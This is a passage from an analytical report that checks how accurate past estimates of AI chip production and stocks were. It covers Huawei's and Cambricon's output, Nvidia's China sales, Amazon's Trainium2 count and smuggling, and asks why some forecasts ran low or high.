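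The low ratios are less reliable than they look because five of them depend on the same later figure, IDC's 812,000. If that count is a quarter too high because it includes small cards, the true number is about 650,000. Bernstein's R would then rise to 1.08 and SemiAnalysis's to 1.24, while the Commerce Department's would still be no more than 0.31. Of the five rows with strong checks, four are above 1, so most of the evidence that analysts usually underestimate China comes from rows with weaker checks.

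### Methods that ran low

Estimates based on foundry capacity and yield were too low when a chip designer had dies from another foundry or from earlier production. Counting only SMIC's new wafers misses Huawei's dies from TSMC and Cambricon's chips already in production. Yield mattered less. Mizuho put SMIC's yield at only about 30% and still came within 14% of IDC's total for Huawei. At 80 dies per wafer, that yield gives 24 good dies, so 700,000 chips with one or two dies each would take 2,400 to 4,900 wafers a month before packaging losses, which SMIC had the capacity to make. But if Mizuho assumed that SMIC made all the dies, it got close to the total by counting TSMC's dies as SMIC's.

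Patel and colleagues produced the lowest serious forecast of Huawei's output by treating the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limit. They assumed that every Ascend chip needed HBM, but Huawei designed one that probably didn't. IDC's count of shipments is a better check on their 2026 forecast than Epoch AI's model. TechNode reports that IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the top of the forecast for the whole year. If the first half makes up the same share of the year as in 2025, about 37%, Huawei will ship roughly 1.55 million chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million.

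The mix of chips behind that total is more doubtful. Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* that Huawei would not start full-scale shipments of the 950PR until the second half. If so, most of the 572,000 must be 910Cs, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had enough HBM for only 430,000 of those in the whole year. Epoch AI also dates mass production of the 950PR to the first quarter, which would resolve the conflict if Huawei delivered the chips promptly. Otherwise, Huawei had more HBM than Epoch AI estimates, or IDC is counting cheaper cards.

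Ignoring component limits can cause the opposite error, as it probably did when US officials expected "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

Newspapers' unnamed sources mostly gave figures for Huawei that were too low. Many of these figures were plans that readers mistook for output. Cambricon's target of 500,000 accelerators for 2026, by contrast, is probably too high. IDC's market shares imply that the company shipped about 100,000 in the first half (5% of roughly 2 million), so it would have to ship about 400,000 in the second half to meet its target.

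### Methods that ran high or had no clear direction

IDC's Nvidia count is far above the number of leading AI chips consistent with Nvidia's accounts, and its newer figures make the gap harder to explain by late deliveries. IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, which implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Subtracting that from IDC's 2.2 million for all of 2025 leaves about a million for the second half, when Nvidia sold China only about 5,000 H20s. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300. If they did, IDC's count includes some smuggled chips.

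Official assessments have erred in both directions. The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was too low, and the administration's for 2026 was probably too high. China's own total roughly agrees with outside counts. All three are hard to use because officials did not explain what they had included.

It is too early to tell which way detection-rate models err, because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate has not been independently checked. The same kind of arithmetic can be tested on Amazon's chips.

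### What the Amazon and Nvidia checks show

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips from two data-centre campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi. Its published account of the evidence puts about 714,000 chips at the first and 320,000 at the second. To get from these campuses to all of Amazon's chips, Epoch AI needed two more numbers:

total = chips at the two campuses ÷ (campuses' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

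Epoch AI put the campuses' share at 70–85% and Anthropic's at 60–90%. Multiplying the middle values gives 58%, so the campuses' 1.03 million chips imply a total of about 1.8 million. The January estimate of 2.5 million implies that the campuses held only 41% of the total. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million implies 74%, near the maximum the two ranges allow. Either Amazon had fewer chips elsewhere than Epoch AI thought, or the campuses held fewer than the satellite images and company statements suggested. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's number in March.

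The estimates for China use the same division. Epoch AI divides detected smuggling by 25%, and ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate divides the chips it can account for by 20%. For Amazon, the result was 1.8 times too high even though the visible part was apparently about three-quarters of the whole. A smaller visible share leaves more room for error. The Federal Reserve staff avoid this problem by not scaling up their total for verified Chinese systems, but their figure is therefore only a lower bound.

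A supply-chain forecast was more accurate. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis put 2025 production at about four times that of 2024, which implies a two-year total of about 1.375 million (1.1 million × 1.25), within 2% of Amazon's figure. The match was partly luck, because chips leave TSMC well before they reach a data centre. Still, it suggests that capacity-based estimates need not be too low. TSMC made the Trainium2, so there was no second foundry to overlook.

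Epoch AI's revenue model underestimated the number of Nvidia Blackwell chips by 15% and overestimated the number of Hoppers by 8%. Its combined total was 6.84 million chips, compared with the 7 million implied by Huang's figures, so part of the error may come from counting Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. Moving the revenue from the extra 300,000 Hoppers to Blackwell would add about 210,000 Blackwells, a little under half of the Blackwell shortfall. Price estimates that were slightly too high could explain the rest.

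The Hopper match deserves less credit. In January, Epoch AI fixed a bug that made its code use higher prices than intended. The corrected model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The assumed price matters a great deal. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which at Huang's average of $25,000 per chip implies 5 million chips, 25% too many. Estimates for Cambricon based on audited revenue and plausible prices had errors of about the same size.

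Revenue models were more accurate than inference from sites because they start from total revenue. Nvidia's accounts cover every chip it sold, and public quotes limit the error in the assumed price. For example, Epoch AI's range for a B200-based system is $33,000 to $42,000. An estimate based on two campuses leaves the number of chips elsewhere unconstrained. Huawei's accounts don't include a comparable total for its AI chips.

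### Estimates that repeat one another

More than a quarter of ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China depends on SemiAnalysis's estimate for one chip, the Ascend 910C. It includes 650,000 910Cs, worth 499,000 of the total 1.8 million H100e. If Bernstein was right about 2025 instead, there were 250,000 fewer 910Cs and 150,000 more 910Bs, and ChinaTalk's total would fall by about 140,000 H100e, or 8%.

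Repetition can also make an estimate sound more certain. Mizuho's analyst wrote that Ascend shipments were "potentially at 700k+ units". Wccftech's headline, *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units Of Its Ascend 910*, changed "potentially" to "will likely". TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), which cited Wccftech, omitted the qualifier from its headline. A reader who found all three might think that three sources had independently reached the same estimate.

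Customs data are one way out of this loop. In October 2026, Epoch AI used trade records to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China. That is close to the 9% in ChinaTalk's count of chips inside the country, though the two cover slightly different periods. The agreement is a useful check on import estimates, but the 10% also includes chips made in China, which customs data don't cover.

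### Mismatched units and scope

In 2026 a Tom's Hardware headline put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, while IDC put it at 34% for the first half. Both figures could be defensible if the headline covered only Nvidia's leading AI chips and IDC counted every accelerator.

Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler whether the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 referred to Huawei's chips or to all Chinese AI chips. Kessler's answer made clear that it meant Huawei's Ascend chips. Nobody seems to have asked the far more important question of who made the dies in those chips.

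Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* states that its Chinese total excludes smuggled chips. Using that total for all of China's compute understates it by about a third, if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right.

Converting chips to H100e creates errors that don't show up in a unit count, for Google's chips as well as Huawei's. When Epoch AI changed its assumptions about when Google's different chips came out, the estimated number of chips rose by 5% and their estimated computing power rose by 36%.

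### Intervals

Most of the Huawei estimates have no uncertainty interval. The Financial Times, Bernstein, Mizuho, SemiAnalysis and IDC each gave a single number or a minimum, so readers cannot tell whether an R of 0.86 surprised the forecaster or was well within the expected error.

Smuggling estimates have the opposite fault, which is that their intervals are too wide. Almost any later finding would have fallen inside the CNAS interval for 2024. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is above Grunewald and Aird's interval, even though the top of that interval is more than 1,300 times the bottom. This is partly because of the new controls.

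Epoch AI's interval for Huawei in 2025 is probably too narrow. The upper bound is only 1.4 times the lower bound, whereas it is about twice the lower bound in most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales data. Huawei publishes no chip sales figures, yet its interval is narrower than those for several companies that publish detailed accounts.

### Policy, profit or missing supply

Some errors suited their authors' interests. IFP, which favours controls, argued that Chinese companies "cannot produce AI chips at scale". McGuire made the same case and gave too low a figure for Huawei. McGuire also argued that the 910C was weak, citing DeepSeek researchers who had found that it performs 60% as well as an H100, though its specifications suggest about 76%. The lower figure helped McGuire's argument, but it may be fair, since DeepSeek had used the chip.

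Companies have leaned toward overestimates. ChinaTalk reports that Nvidia's Huang, whose company wanted to sell to China, argued on a podcast that China already had enough compute to build frontier AI. He cited its production of "60% of the world's mainstream chips", most of which are unrelated to AI. But Nvidia also played down smuggling, which would make estimates too low. Huawei's Xu claimed that Huawei outsold Nvidia in China, although Huawei conceded in its press release, according to ServerNews, that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Two weeks later, IDC's count for the first half of 2026 put Nvidia ahead by 19%. Xu may have meant revenue or more recent months.

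This explanation predicts errors that did not occur. An author who wanted stricter controls would give a low figure for Huawei, to show that controls work, and a high one for smuggling, to show that they need better enforcement. Grunewald and Fist argued that smuggling "significantly undermines" US policy and made a generous assumption about how much each seller moved, yet their estimate was 20% below Epoch AI's. That comparison is a weak check, but it gives no sign of exaggeration. Patel and colleagues argued that controls were working, but the same article gave one of the highest estimates of Huawei's 2025 output. Epoch AI concluded that controls had made it much harder for Huawei to compete, but its figure for Huawei's chips in 2026 was five times what SemiAnalysis had forecast.

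Missing supply channels explain the low estimates better than the estimators' motives do. Estimates that proved too low omitted or underweighted chips with TSMC dies, Ascends without HBM, Cambricon's unfinished inventory or bulk purchases by foreign cloud companies. JP Morgan was off by a factor of four on Cambricon, though it had no obvious reason to want the company to look small. Missing channels don't explain the high estimates, but most of those also have ordinary causes, such as a policy that changed or a guessed share. Epoch AI also had no evident stake in how many chips Amazon owned.

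Motive seems to have more influence on which estimates people repeat. In December 2025, McGuire still treated 400,000 as the top of the range for Huawei, although higher figures had been public for months. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund likewise pairs the official 200,000 for Huawei with the CNAS figure for smuggling. Both numbers came from serious sources and help the case for controls.
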